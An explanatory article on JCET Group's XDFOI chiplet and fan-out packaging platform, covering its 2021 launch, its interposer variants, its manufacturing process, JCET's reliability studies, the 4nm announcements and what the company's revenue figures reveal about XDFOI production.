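# XDFOI: JCET Group's chiplet and fan-out packaging platform

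## JCET, and how several dies are joined in one package

XDFOI is a line of chip packages from JCET Group, the largest chip packaging and testing company in mainland China. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and an XDFOI package can hold several dies, wired together closely enough to work as one larger chip. JCET launched the line in July 2021 for processors and AI accelerators. According to TechNode (2024), the chip industry long treated packaging as a cheap and undemanding last step. Packaging now matters more in China. *China's JCET to build new plant in Shanghai* (Shen, 2026) links its importance to US export controls, which restrict Chinese access to advanced foundries (companies that manufacture dies to other firms' designs) such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

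### JCET and the 2021 launch

Jiangsu Changjiang Electronics Technology (JCET) is an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, which packages and tests dies that other companies make. TrendForce's *Top 10 OSAT Companies of 2024 Revealed* (2025) ranks JCET third in the world for 2024 with revenue of $5 billion, behind Taiwan's ASE at $18.54 billion and the American firm Amkor at $6.32 billion. For 2025, JCET (2026) reported record revenue of RMB 38.87 billion, very roughly $5.5 billion, from eight plants in China, Korea and Singapore. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was RMB 19.53 billion, and revenue from computing electronics grew 40.4 per cent year on year (JCET, 2026).

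JCET attributes RMB 27 billion of its 2025 revenue to advanced packaging, but its results release gives no separate figure for XDFOI. Advanced packaging is a loose category that, in TechNode's list, includes chip-scale packages and packages with built-in antennas as well as multi-die products.

JCET gained much of its experience with fan-out packaging by buying STATS ChipPAC, a Singapore OSAT, for $780 million. In fan-out packaging, the wiring spreads beyond the edge of the die, which leaves room for more contacts or for several dies. STATS ChipPAC had been making these packages in volume for years when the deal closed on 5 August 2015, according to Yole Group's *Better technology, stronger together*. It had shipped 1.5 billion of them by March 2017 (STATS ChipPAC, 2017). That total shows long practice with the basic process, but not experience with large packages containing many dies.

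In 2013, STATS ChipPAC engineers also presented a design for large packages in which fan-out wiring replaced the silicon wiring layer that other manufacturers put under a group of dies (Lau, 2022, *Recent Advances and Trends in Advanced Packaging*). JCET proposed a similar design eight years later.

On 6 July 2021, JCET (2021) announced XDFOI as a family of fan-out packages for CPUs, GPUs, AI and 5G chips, and FPGAs (chips whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture). JCET promised several layers of wiring with lines as narrow as 2 micrometres (µm), and room for memory and passive components beside the processor dies. It called the technology "TSV-free", meaning that it does not use through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are metal-filled holes that carry signals or power vertically through silicon. JCET claimed higher performance, higher reliability and lower cost than packages that depend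 on TSVs, but it published no measurements to support these claims and named no customer.

The timetable was a little unclear. JCET's chief technology officer, Choon Heung Lee, said customer trials would begin soon and that he expected mass production to begin in the second half of 2022. According to the highlights at the top of the same release, product validation and mass production would be "completed" in that half-year, a stronger promise if meant literally.

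### Why designers split a chip

A package holds and protects a die, helps to carry its heat away and connects it to a circuit board. In the common flip-chip package, the die sits on solder bumps above a substrate, a small laminate board with copper wiring inside. An oven melts the bumps to make the joints, and a filler called underfill then goes into the gap between the die and the substrate. The substrate's wiring leads to larger solder balls underneath, which connect to the circuit board. This is enough for a single die of moderate size. When a product needs more silicon than one die can sensibly supply, designers turn to chiplets, which are dies designed from the start to work together in the same package as parts of one larger chip.

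One reason to use chiplets is that smaller dies have a higher yield, meaning the share of dies that are good. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If, for illustration, there were one fatal defect in every 10 square centimetres, a die of 800 mm² would have a yield of about 45 per cent and a die of 200 mm² about 82 per cent.

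Cutting the large die into four reduces waste because the manufacturer can test the small dies before assembly and build packages only from good ones. It then discards 18 per cent of the silicon instead of 55. Without this testing, the chance that all four dies in a package are good would be 0.82 to the fourth power, or 45 per cent, the same yield as the large die. Lau reproduces yield curves of this general kind for designs with one to four dies. Assembly has to work nearly every time, however, because each failed package wastes several good dies.

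Lithography sets a harder limit, because the tool that projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer exposes at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at once. Engineers call this area one reticle and measure larger areas in multiples of it. Nvidia's V100 GPU nearly filled one reticle at 815 mm² (Patel, 2022, *Advanced Packaging Part 2*), and it still needed memory alongside it.

Splitting a chip also lets designers choose a different process node for each part. A process node, such as 4nm, is the generation of transistor manufacturing used to make a die, and it does not describe the package. The newest nodes are expensive. Industry estimates in Lau's slides put the cost of designing a chip at $51.3 million for 28nm and $542.2 million for 5nm. *TSMC's 3DFabric* (McLellan, 2021), an account of a TSMC talk, describes the usual remedy of combining dies from the latest node with dies from older, cheaper ones.

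AI processors spend much of their time moving data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds this up by stacking memory dies next to the processor and connecting them through many short wires. According to Lau, the first generation moved 128 gigabytes a second at 1 gigabit a second per pin. A byte is eight bits, so each stack needed 1,024 data connections. Nvidia's P100, with four stacks of second-generation HBM, needed about four thousand.

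### What sits between the dies and the substrate

An ordinary laminate substrate is too coarse for that many wires in so little space. Manufacturers therefore add an interposer, a finer wiring layer between the dies and the substrate. In 2.5D packaging, the dies sit side by side on an interposer, while in 3D packaging, one die sits on top of another.

How much data an interposer can carry depends on two measurements. Line/space, or L/S, is the width of a wire and of the gap beside it. At 2/2 µm, each wire and its gap take up 4 µm, so 250 wires fit into a millimetre on one layer. Microbump pitch is the centre-to-centre distance between the small solder joints that connect a die to the interposer. Lau describes an early FPGA product from Xilinx and TSMC with a pitch of 45 µm and more than 50,000 microbumps on each die. That pitch allows nearly 500 joints per square millimetre, compared with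 about six at the 0.4 mm pitch of the solder balls on a phone processor's package.

TSMC sells three types of interposer under the name CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), the package family used in most leading AI accelerators. The types differ mainly in how much silicon they contain.

CoWoS-S, the original version of TSMC's CoWoS, puts the dies on a **silicon interposer with TSVs**. The interposer is a single slab of silicon, normally without transistors. TSMC patterns fine copper wires on it with the same kind of tools that make chips, and TSVs carry signals and power down through it to the substrate. By Lau's figures, the wires in the Xilinx product repeat every 0.4 µm, which makes them ten times as dense as wiring with 2 µm lines and 2 µm spaces. That density suits HBM, and Nvidia used CoWoS-S for the P100, V100 and A100.

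A large silicon interposer is expensive, and the reticle limit applies to it as much as to a processor. TSMC gets round the limit by stitching, or exposing neighbouring fields so that their wires meet at the seam. Patel reported in January 2022 that TSMC could ship silicon interposers of three reticles, but he listed the limits of stitching among the reasons to look at other designs. The customer also pays for silicon under the whole assembly, including the middle of a large GPU, where few wires between dies need to run.

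The interposer in TSMC's CoWoS-R is a stack of redistribution layers (RDLs) instead of a slab of silicon. Each RDL is a thin layer of metal wiring in insulating polymer. Signals pass between the layers through small openings in the polymer, so the interposer needs no through-silicon vias (TSVs). TSMC gives the minimum line/space as 2/2 µm, the same figure that JCET announced for XDFOI.

The polymer stack is also less rigid than silicon. Dies and substrate expand by different amounts as they heat up, which strains the solder joints between them. TSMC says the RDLs and the underfill beneath them buffer this strain, and adds in its Chinese-language description that this helps it build larger packages.

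The drawback is lower wiring density. In CoWoS-R, TSMC alternates signal wires with ground wires to reduce interference, which leaves room for about 125 signals per millimetre on each layer. At that density, the 1,024 data connections of one HBM stack would take up about 8 mm of die edge if they all ran on one layer. Using more layers reduces the edge length needed, but each added layer is another manufacturing step that can introduce defects.

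InFO_oS, short for "integrated fan-out on substrate", gives much the same result with a different process. TSMC's 2021 overview of its packages classes InFO as chip-first and CoWoS as chip-last. In a chip-first process, the manufacturer fixes the dies in place and builds the RDLs onto them, while in a chip-last process it finishes the wiring before attaching the dies. The order matters because a fault in chip-first wiring can ruin good dies already in the package, whereas a chip-last manufacturer can inspect the wiring before attaching any dies. Patel nevertheless thinks most readers can ignore the distinction.

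TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* describes the company's progress with InFO_oS by 2021. Its engineers were working on network switches, whose capacity had grown from 6.4 to 25.6 terabits a second, and had concluded that a single die on an advanced node could no longer meet the demand at an acceptable cost. Their test vehicle joined two logic dies and eight input/output dies through five RDLs at 2/2 µm, over an area of 2,100 mm², or about 2.5 reticles. They reported an electrical yield above 95 per cent for the connections between dies. The test vehicle was not a product, but it showed that polymer wiring could join ten dies over an area much larger than one reticle.

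In the phone version of InFO, by contrast, TSMC embeds one processor die in moulding compound and builds RDLs on it in place of a package substrate, and a separate memory package goes on top. Lau's cross-section of Apple's 2016 A10 processor shows such a package, about 15 mm across and less than a millimetre thick, with no second large die beside the processor.

**Silicon bridges in an RDL interposer.** CoWoS-L is a compromise between a full silicon interposer and a polymer one. Most of the interposer consists of RDLs, but TSMC embeds small pieces of silicon with very fine wiring, called local silicon interconnects, where neighbouring dies exchange a lot of data. 3D InCites' *IFTLE 464 TSMC's Family of Packaging Technologies Are Built on 3D Fabric* (2020) reports that the assembly is cheaper than a full silicon interposer and has a similar signal density. Because the bridges are small, the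 package can grow without a correspondingly large slab of silicon. TSMC cited relief from the slab's size limit as an advantage in 2022, when it was still developing CoWoS-L, and says production began in 2024. The drawbacks are that the manufacturer has more parts to make and position accurately, and that designers who need dense wiring away from the bridges have only the RDLs to use.

OSATs can build bridge packages too. ASE, the largest of them, built one for AMD's MI200 GPU. According to Patel, ASE places the bridge on a temporary glass carrier, adds copper pillars, builds the RDLs, and attaches the GPU and memory dies with microbumps. ASE then uses a laser to release the assembly from the glass and mounts it on an ordinary substrate. So ASE, which has no foundry of its own, had already won a demanding customer by the time JCET entered this market.

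These labels are not used consistently. Lau mostly reserves "2.5D" for interposers with TSVs and classifies RDL interposers as "2.3D". In 2021 JCET compared XDFOI with "2.5D TSV-based" packages, but its current product description uses the name XDFOI for 2D, 2.5D and 3D packages. JCET's launch phrase, "silicon based, TSV-free", does not make the construction clear either. Multiple RDLs at 2 µm suggest a polymer interposer, but the release does not specify whether any version also contained silicon bridges.

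## How an XDFOI package is built and what tests have shown

XDFOI is a family of packages, and JCET's later publications indicate that some of them contain the through-silicon vias (TSVs) that the 2021 launch release ruled out. Two months after that release, JCET's technology chief, Choon Heung Lee, described XDFOI more loosely in the newspaper 中国电子报 (2021), saying that its basic platform was a 2.5D process without TSVs that allowed for 2D, 2.5D and 3D packages. *Warpage and Reliability Study of Large Size XDFOI FO-MCM fcBGA*, by JCET engineers Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), includes a chart of the family with a silicon interposer that has TSVs. Another of their slides labels the RDL process "TSV-Less", so "TSV-free" is accurate for that process but not for everything that JCET sells as XDFOI.

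The 2D packages hold dies side by side in moulding compound, with the wiring built directly onto the dies. JCET bases these packages on eWLB and ECP, two older fan-out processes. The 2.5D packages have an interposer made of either RDLs or silicon with TSVs. For 3D, the chart lists dies stacked on other dies, on a wafer or on a fan-out module. Yang and colleagues give step-by-step processes only for packages with side-by-side dies.

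JCET has since added letters to the name to distinguish versions. In October 2023, Chen, Bian and colleagues, also at JCET, called the version with an RDL interposer XDFOI-O, where the O stands for "organic". By December 2026 there was also an XDFOI-T, with TSVs in a silicon interposer, and an XDFOI-B, with silicon bridges embedded in an RDL interposer, according to IT之家's *长电科技：3 倍光罩尺寸 XDFOI-T、5.5 倍光罩尺寸 XDFOI-B 均已小批量生产* (2026). The three are structured like TSMC's CoWoS-R, CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L, respectively.

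### Wiring first, dies last

JCET makes XDFOI-O in the chip-last order, which it calls RDL-first. It builds the RDLs one at a time on a carrier, a blank wafer that serves only as a flat, rigid support. Each RDL consists of a polymer layer with small openings (vias) and a copper pattern. A cross-section from Yang and colleagues has four polymer and four metal layers, and Chen and colleagues give six of each as the maximum.

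Next, a machine turns each die face down and solders its microbumps to pads on the finished wiring. Neighbouring dies can be as little as 60 to 100 µm apart. Underfill goes into the gap beneath the dies, and moulding compound covers the whole wafer. JCET then removes the carrier and grinds the top of the wafer until the backs of the dies are bare. (In the two JCET publications, Yang and colleagues remove the carrier first, while Chen and colleagues grind first.) Larger solder bumps, called C4 bumps, go on the side where the carrier was. The last step, a metal coating on the bare backs of the dies, is optional. JCET (2023) says it improves cooling, electromagnetic shielding and yield.

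After dicing, each piece is a module that JCET can treat like one large die. JCET solders the module to a laminate substrate, adds underfill, attaches a stiffening ring and puts solder balls on the underside. JCET says the interposer can be as thin as 50 µm. The interposer carries some of the wiring that the substrate would otherwise need, so the substrate can be smaller.

None of this is unique to JCET. Amkor, the second-largest OSAT, described a similar RDL-first process in *Heterogeneous Integration Using Organic Interposer Technology* (2020). According to Amkor, unwanted electrical effects in a silicon interposer limit signals between dies to about 4 GHz, and replacing the silicon with polymer removes that limit. Chen and colleagues add that an OSAT can make the copper wires larger than those on a silicon interposer, which lowers their resistance and signal loss.

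### Dies first, and why the order matters

In the chip-first process, JCET cuts the dies from their original wafers, places them on a metal carrier, moulds compound around them and detaches the carrier. The result is a "reconstituted" wafer, a disc of moulding compound with dies set into it. JCET then builds the polymer and metal layers on this disc, adds bumps, grinds the back and cuts out the modules.

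Chip-first assembly saves some steps. Chip Scale Review (2022) describes a large chip-first module, not made by JCET, in which copper vias connect the dies directly to the RDLs, so it needs no microbumps and no underfill between the dies and the RDLs.

In chip-first packaging, the loss of good dies to faulty wiring grows with the number of layers. If, for illustration, each RDL came out right 98 per cent of the time, six layers would all be right in about 89 per cent of modules (0.98 to the sixth power). A chip-first manufacturer would throw away the other 11 per cent with all their dies inside, whereas an RDL-first manufacturer can leave the faulty positions without working dies. This is more valuable with finer wiring, which brings more defects, as Davis and San Jose (2025) point out about their own fan-out process in *M-Series Fan-out Interposer Technology (MFIT) with vertical interconnect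 blocks*.

Chip-first also suffers from die shift. Moulding compound pushes on the dies as it flows and shrinks as it hardens, so the dies end up slightly out of place before any wiring exists. A 10 µm wide via landing on a 20 µm wide pad has a margin of 5 µm on each side, and a die that has moved further than that will not connect properly. The manufacturer can sometimes move the wiring pattern to match if there is only one die in a module, but no single correction works for several dies that have each moved in a different direction. In the RDL-first process, the pads are already in their final positions when the dies are attached, and molten solder tends to pull a slightly misplaced die into line.

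RDL-first has its own weakness, the number of solder joints it needs. A 100 mm² die with bumps over its whole face at a 40 µm pitch has 62,500 joints. For 99 per cent of such dies to attach without a bad joint, no more than about one joint in six million can fail.

### Dimensions and the 2023 roadmap

Yang and colleagues published a roadmap with two versions of the RDL process.

| | Standard | Advanced |
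|---|---|---|
| Microbump pitch | 40 µm | 40 µm |
| Maximum number of RDLs | 5 | 6 |
| Minimum via size | 10 µm | 8 µm |
| Minimum land size (the pad under a via) | 20 µm | 17 µm |
| Minimum line/space | 2/2 µm | 1.5/2.5 µm |
| Thickness of metal on the back | 0.75–1 µm | 1–10 µm |
| Maximum module size | 44 × 44 mm | 65 × 65 mm (planned for 2024) |

JCET labels the 44 by 44 mm module "reticle size", presumably referring to the larger exposure field of a lithography tool made for packaging. It cannot mean the usual 26 by 33 mm reticle, because the module's area of 1,936 mm² is about 2.3 times as large. The planned 65 by 65 mm module would have an area of 4,225 mm², or 4.9 times that of the usual reticle.

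The newest published sizes are for the versions that contain silicon. According to IT之家, JCET said in December 2026 that it was making XDFOI-T at 3 reticles and XDFOI-B at 5.5 reticles in small volumes. If these are standard reticles, the areas are about 2,570 and 4,720 mm². JCET was also working with customers on a 3.5-reticle silicon interposer and an 8-reticle bridge version. The bridge version in small-volume production is only slightly larger than the RDL module that JCET had planned for 2024.

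Although their line/space figures differ, both versions fit the same number of wires into a given width. The number of wires per millimetre on one layer is 1000/(L + S), where L is the line width and S the spacing, both in micrometres. L + S is 4 µm in both versions, so each has room for 250 wires per millimetre. The advanced version has narrower wires and wider gaps, which should reduce interference between neighbouring wires but increase resistance. *Die-to-Die Interconnect Design and Simulation for 2.3D Organic Interposer Package* (2021) gives a minimum line/space of 0.4/0.4 µm for a silicon interposer, which leaves room for 1,250 wires per millimetre.

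The advanced version does fit more wires where they have to pass between lands. With 20 µm lands every 40 µm, the openings are 20 µm wide, enough for four 2 µm wires with 2 µm gaps on both sides of each. With 17 µm lands, the openings are 23 µm wide and fit five 1.5 µm wires with 2.5 µm gaps. This raises the density in the crowded area under a die from 100 to 125 wires per millimetre, provided that every microbump has a land on that layer. The sixth RDL adds more room.

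Fitting enough joints is the easier part of supporting HBM. A 40 µm pitch gives 25 joints per millimetre in each direction, or 625 per square millimetre. At that density, the 1,024 data lines of an HBM3 stack need 1.6 mm², and the 2,048 of an HBM4 stack need 3.3 mm². Even with several times as many joints for power, ground and control signals, all the joints would fit under a memory stack, which is roughly a centimetre wide.

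The wires are a tighter fit. With every second wire grounded, as in TSMC's CoWoS-R, HBM3 needs about 8 mm of die edge on one layer. HBM4 needs 16.4 mm, which is too much for one stack, but only 8.2 mm if its wires are spread over two layers. By this calculation, five or six RDLs are enough for either and leave layers for power, although the lands under the dies will use up part of the margin. The number of wires needed is still growing. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) mentions the doubled number of connections in HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, in its account of how AI packages are reaching their limits.

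Long, closely spaced wires weaken signals and interfere with each other, so a wire count alone does not show that a link will run at full speed. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report electrical measurements of an HBM connection. It may be relevant that JCET describes XDFOI-T, the version with a silicon interposer, as the one for joining large computing dies to HBM. In September 2026 JCET also signed an agreement for a project in Wuxi to develop and industrialise 2.5D packaging with silicon interposers, according to 证券时报's *长电科技高端先进封测项目在无锡签约落地*.

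### The warpage and reliability study

The uneven expansion that strains solder joints also bends large packages and wafers. This warpage makes a wafer hard to process accurately. Yang and colleagues measured warpage on eight layouts with one to four dies. The module had an area of 1,200 mm² and sat on a 20-layer substrate with a stiffening ring. The substrate had an area of 6,000 mm², or about 77 mm on a side if square.

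JCET started with the reconstituted wafers, before any wiring was added. For layouts with two, three and four dies of the same thickness, the wafers bent by 1.63, 1.57 and 1.60 mm, so the number of dies made almost no difference. Die thickness, which JCET labels T, T1 and T2 without giving values, made a large difference. For the three-die layout, the wafer bent by 2.35 mm at thickness T1 and 3.13 mm at T2.

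Yang and colleagues then tracked the warpage of five of the layouts through the wiring steps. All values are in millimetres and in the same direction.

| After this step | 3 dies, all T | 2 dies, T1 and T | 3 dies, T1/T/T1 | 3 dies, all T1 | 3 dies, all T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 1.69 | 1.84 | 1.75 | 2.35 | 3.13 |
| First polymer layer | 1.52 | 2.47 | 1.87 | 2.37 | 4.06 |
| First metal layer | 1.90 | 2.52 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 2.55 |
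| Second polymer layer | 1.50 | 2.31 | 1.79 | 2.58 | not measured |
| Second metal layer | 2.02 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.89 | 1.75 |

The wafer with T2 dies had 4.06 mm of warpage after the first polymer layer. A note beside that figure lists a thickness mismatch, a warpage adjustment and grinding, so the engineers' intervention explains at least part of the later improvement in that column. The layout that started with the least warpage ended with the most. Simple rules are hard to draw from these numbers, except that a designer cannot judge the finished wafer from its shape before wiring.

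The reliability results are more uniform. All eight layouts passed an electrical test for open and short circuits and a sound-wave scan for separated layers. They passed at the start, after a standard moisture exposure (level 4 of the industry's moisture-sensitivity scale) and after 1,000 cycles of heating and cooling. Yang and colleagues also cut open samples of three layouts after the cycling. In a separate trial with metal lids, the heat-conducting material under the lid covered 97 to 98.4 per cent of the die area, against a target of 90 per cent.

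These are good results for a module of 1.4 reticles, but the evidence is limited. JCET carried out the study on its own product. It measured how the parts changed shape on three modules per layout, and on only one per layout after assembly on the substrate. JCET gives no sample size for the reliability tests, and without one the passes mean little. Even if all 30 parts in a test survive, the true failure rate could be almost 10 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

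The larger gap is that JCET tested chip-first modules with two metal layers. These had no microbumps, so the passing results don't cover joints at a 40 µm pitch. They also don't cover packages with five or six RDLs, or a 44 by 44 mm module, which has 1.6 times the area of the one tested.

The chip-first study in Chip Scale Review suggests how much these differences can matter. At 250 °C, a 91 by 91 mm package warped 60 per cent more than a 74 by 74 mm one. After repeated heating to soldering temperature, some copper lines cracked in the second RDL, under the edge of the main die. The engineers changed the RDL design, and both packages then passed a longer list of tests, which included damp heat and storage at 150 °C as well as moisture exposure and thermal cycling. JCET reported no damp-heat or hot-storage tests. The Taiwanese packaging company SPIL reported both for its own multi-layer RDLs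 in an earlier issue of Chip Scale Review (2022), with 192 hours of damp heat and 1,000 hours of hot storage.

### Simulated stress and cracked dies

Some of JCET's other evidence comes from computer models. In *Study on CPI behaviors of X Dimension Fan-Out Integration (XDFOI) packages*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) modelled three members of the family, covering both chip-first and chip-last processes. CPI stands for chip-package interaction, the mechanical effect that a die and its package have on each other. They used finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks and calculates the forces on each, to estimate the highest stress on the insulating layers at successive stages of building a package. Materials that expand differently meet at these layers. JCET turned the results into design rules, which help engineers reject bad designs early but are based on predictions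 and do not show how long a real package lasts.

The work on XDFOI-O is more directly about manufacturing. It began because some dies had cracked when JCET ground the wafer thin, which seriously reduced the yield. In the journal version of the study, *Study on the Manufacturability of X Dimension Fan Out Integration Package*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) describe a significant mismatch in thermal expansion within XDFOI-O. They say that a poor layout can cause excessive stress and enough wafer warpage to disrupt the production line. In its launch release, JCET had promised that XDFOI would be more reliable than packages with TSVs.

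In the 2023 version, Chen and colleagues modelled a 19 by 16 mm module with a large computing die, a smaller memory die and a tiny input/output die. The three dies cover only about 60 per cent of the module. The rest would be soft polymer, so the engineers filled some of that space with blank pieces of silicon called stiffeners. They compared three arrangements, with the stiffeners either glued down with film or soldered like real dies.

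In most cases the simulated module warped by 25 to 30 µm. (The millimetre figures in the earlier study are for whole wafers.) One arrangement, with the memory die halfway along one side and an extra stiffener, reduced this by about 30 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about whether its stiffeners were glued or soldered. With glue, that arrangement had less stress in the dies and the moulding compound, but more in the solder bumps of the working dies.

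A second model simulated the grinding. Small dies often arrive thinner than large ones because their supplier has to thin them before cutting them apart. In the module, a thin die therefore has polymer above it where its neighbours have silicon. When the grinding wheel pressed down in the simulation, stress concentrated around the thin die, where the real cracks had appeared. The stress was worse when underfill had crept onto the back of the die, because underfill is softer than moulding compound and gives less support.

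The model is simple. It treats the wheel as a rigid body pressing on the wafer and leaves out most of its rotation, so its agreement with the real cracks is better evidence for the explanation than for any particular stress value. Chen and colleagues advise designers to move small, thin dies away from places where stress would build up. For a customer who buys dies from several suppliers, this means settling the thickness of each die before fixing the layout.

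## The 4nm announcements and what JCET has produced since

JCET has made two announcements about packaging 4nm chips. The first is undated but probably appeared in mid-2022. In it, JCET said it had "realized the packaging of 4nm chips for mobile phones" and had also packaged CPU, GPU and radio chips together. "Realized" could mean anything from producing a batch of working samples to packaging chips for millions of phones.

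JCET described XDFOI later in the same release, in a general passage on multi-die packaging, but did not say that the phone chips used it. They probably did not, because a phone processor is usually a single die with a memory package on top, and JCET's half-year report, *2025 年半年度报告* (2025), lists three other types of package for these processors. JCET made this less clear by calling 4nm "a part of chiplet packaging introduction", although a 4nm die can also be packaged alone.

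### The release of January 2023

On 5 January 2023, JCET announced that XDFOI had entered high-volume manufacturing "as planned". It had promised to start in the second half of 2022. In the same sentence, JCET said it had "synchronously" achieved high-volume manufacturing of "integrated packaging at 4nm chips" for international customers, with a maximum packaging area of about 1,500 mm².

It is unclear whether the 4nm products used XDFOI. If "synchronously" only means "at the same time", JCET was reporting two achievements that need not be connected. *Chinese leading packaging company JCET starts mass production* (Gao, 2023), from the Chinese trade press, takes it this way, reporting the start of XDFOI production and then that JCET had "also shipped" 4nm products with several dies. "Shipped" is also a weaker claim, since a company can ship a product without making it in high volume. A connection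 is still plausible, though JCET did not state one, because the rest of its release is about XDFOI and XDFOI is meant for products like these.

The area is also ambiguous. If 1,500 mm² is the area of the module that holds the dies and their fine wiring, the module is about 1.7 reticles, somewhat larger than the 1,200 mm² module in JCET's reliability study. If it is the area of the whole package, the package is about 39 mm on a side, only a quarter the area of the substrate in that study. Gao's version suggests the whole package, because it gives the figure as the area of a "system-in-package", a loose term for several components in one package. Many such packages don't need 2 µm wiring. Either way, the largest product was much too big to be an ordinary phone processor, so JCET was not just repeating its earlier announcement.

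JCET did not name the customers, products or plants involved, and it gave no volume or yield figures. "High-volume manufacturing" has no agreed threshold, so an outsider could not have checked the claim in 2023.

### What 4nm means for a packager

A 4nm die is already finished when it reaches JCET. JCET explains in its half-year report that a chip designer first hires a foundry to make the wafers, then a packager to package and test the dies. In early 2023, the foundry for a 4nm design would have been TSMC or Samsung. The "4nm" refers to the foundry's transistors, which JCET does not make.

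The process node does affect package design. On a newer node, the same circuit fits into a smaller die, which leaves less room for bumps. If a die shrinks to half its area and keeps the same number of connections, a bump pitch of 130 µm has to fall to about 92 µm. Heat also becomes harder to remove, because the circuit's power rarely falls as fast as its area.

Advanced dies are also more delicate because foundries insulate their copper wires with porous materials, which help signals travel faster but crack easily. As the package cools after soldering, it shrinks unevenly, and the bumps pull on the insulator. A packager has to choose materials, a bump layout and heating steps that keep this pull from breaking the die. JCET's computer models of stress in the insulating layers address this problem.

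None of these demands determines how dense the package wiring must be. A 4nm die can sit by itself on an ordinary laminate substrate. Conversely, the early Xilinx product had far finer package wiring than XDFOI's RDLs, although its dies were on the much older 28nm node. A packager's 4nm announcement is therefore weak evidence about its chiplet technology.

Some of the press coverage missed this. Ma (2023), in the China Daily article *JCET hits significant high-tech microchip milestone*, cited unnamed experts who saw a breakthrough for the country's packaging industry. Ma also merged the two halves of JCET's sentence, reporting that JCET had used chiplet technologies to produce 4nm packages for foreign customers. The article did make clear that the achievement was in packaging. Liang and Lin's headline, *JCET starts shipping 4nm chips with Chiplet technology*, doesn't mention packaging. Their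 article opens by saying that Chinese foundries were limited to 14nm, or at most to 7nm with yields too low for commercial production. Someone who read only the headline might conclude that JCET had got past this limit, but another company had made the dies.

There is still a fair case for taking the announcement seriously. 4nm dies are some of the most expensive silicon available, and poor assembly would ruin them. A customer that buys them can go to ASE or Amkor instead, and it normally puts a packager through months of qualification tests before placing large orders. If foreign customers gave JCET this work, they had examined its assembly and found it good enough, which would be better evidence of quality than JCET's tests of its own products.

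It would not show much about China's packaging industry, however, because the 4nm work may have taken place in Korea or Singapore. JCET's overseas plants had revenue of RMB 11.1 billion in the first half of 2025, about 60 per cent of the group's total. JCET had also already served foreign customers for years.

### Looking for XDFOI in the accounts

If XDFOI entered high-volume manufacturing at the beginning of 2023, it should have had some visible effect on JCET's revenue by 2025. JCET publishes no figure for XDFOI, and the closest substitutes all have serious flaws.

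| Revenue in 2025 | RMB billion | Share of group | Problem as a measure of XDFOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced packaging" | 27 | 69% | Includes many simpler packages |
| Computing electronics | 8.28 | 21% | Includes memory |
| JCET Microelectronics | 0.204 | 0.5% | Covers only one plant, which may also make other products |

The advanced-packaging figure comes from JCET. The others come from the broker Kaiyuan Securities (2026), in *营收创历史新高，百亿资本开支奠定增长动能*.

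JCET Microelectronics is a subsidiary in Jiangyin, JCET's home city, that packages chips for high-performance computing and similar uses. According to JCET (2025), it was commissioned in 2024. In its half-year report, JCET said the subsidiary had revenue of RMB 42.7 million in the first half of 2025, or 0.23 per cent of the group's, and a net loss of RMB 128 million. JCET said the plant was still introducing products and had no revenue from volume production yet. In the same report, it wrote that XDFOI had entered volume production.

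Kaiyuan's full-year figure implies that revenue rose to about RMB 161 million in the second half, nearly four times the first-half total. Production was evidently growing, though from almost nothing. The Huaxin Securities report *盈利能力复苏，先进封装龙头受益于 AI 算力强劲需求* (庄 and 何, 2026) still listed new plants that were not yet earning revenue from large-scale production among the reasons for JCET's lower profit in 2025.

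The RMB 204 million can't be treated as JCET's revenue from XDFOI, though. JCET announced high-volume manufacturing about a year or more before this plant opened, so any XDFOI packages it made in 2023 must have come from older sites, and some production may have stayed there. One possible site is Jiangyin Changdian Advanced Packaging, a much larger subsidiary with revenue of RMB 1.01 billion in the first half of 2025. JCET does not disclose how much of that revenue, if any, came from XDFOI.

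A packager's revenue can also understate its output, because the customer usually supplies the dies and pays only for assembly and testing. At an illustrative fee of RMB 1,000 per package, RMB 204 million would pay for about 200,000 packages. That would be a respectable number of AI accelerators, but little revenue for a company of JCET's size.

A results meeting in October 2025 provides better evidence, because an investor there asked about the whole company. According to JCET's *长电科技 2025 年第三季度业绩说明会记录* (2025), the investor asked what 2.5D and 3D packaging would contribute to revenue over the next two years, and JCET's managers replied that the contribution would gradually become visible in 2026 and 2027. This implies that 2.5D and 3D packages from all of JCET's plants together were not yet a noticeable source of revenue, almost three years after the January 2023 release. The answer doesn't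 cover the 2D members of the XDFOI family, which JCET may have been making in larger numbers.

The 2023 claim was most likely true in a narrow sense. JCET had probably approved the process for production and had some orders, but too few to fit the usual meaning of "high-volume".

### Growth in 2026

JCET's managers also told the October meeting that the new high-density line in Jiangyin had begun volume production and was ramping up quickly. In its first-quarter 2026 results, JCET (2026) described production at JCET Microelectronics as stable and said more capacity was coming to meet demand.

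The group's computing revenue grew 14.2 per cent year on year in the first quarter of 2026 and 40.4 per cent in the first half, so second-quarter growth must have been well above 40 per cent. Computing made up 22.4 per cent of the group's revenue in the first half of 2025, or about RMB 4.2 billion. The increase a year later was therefore about RMB 1.7 billion, more than eight times what JCET Microelectronics earned in all of 2025.

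XDFOI may account for part of this increase, but memory may account for more. JCET counts memory as computing electronics, and it owns 80 per cent of SanDisk Semiconductor (Shanghai), which packages flash memory. By Kaiyuan's figures, that plant had revenue of RMB 3.62 billion in 2025. JCET's managers said in October that demand for memory exceeded supply and that they expected this to continue. Ordinary flip-chip packages for large processors are another possible source of growth.

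According to IT之家, JCET was still making only small volumes of both XDFOI versions that contain silicon in December 2026. The "stable volume production" at JCET Microelectronics must be mainly of other products, perhaps XDFOI-O, unless JCET uses these terms loosely.

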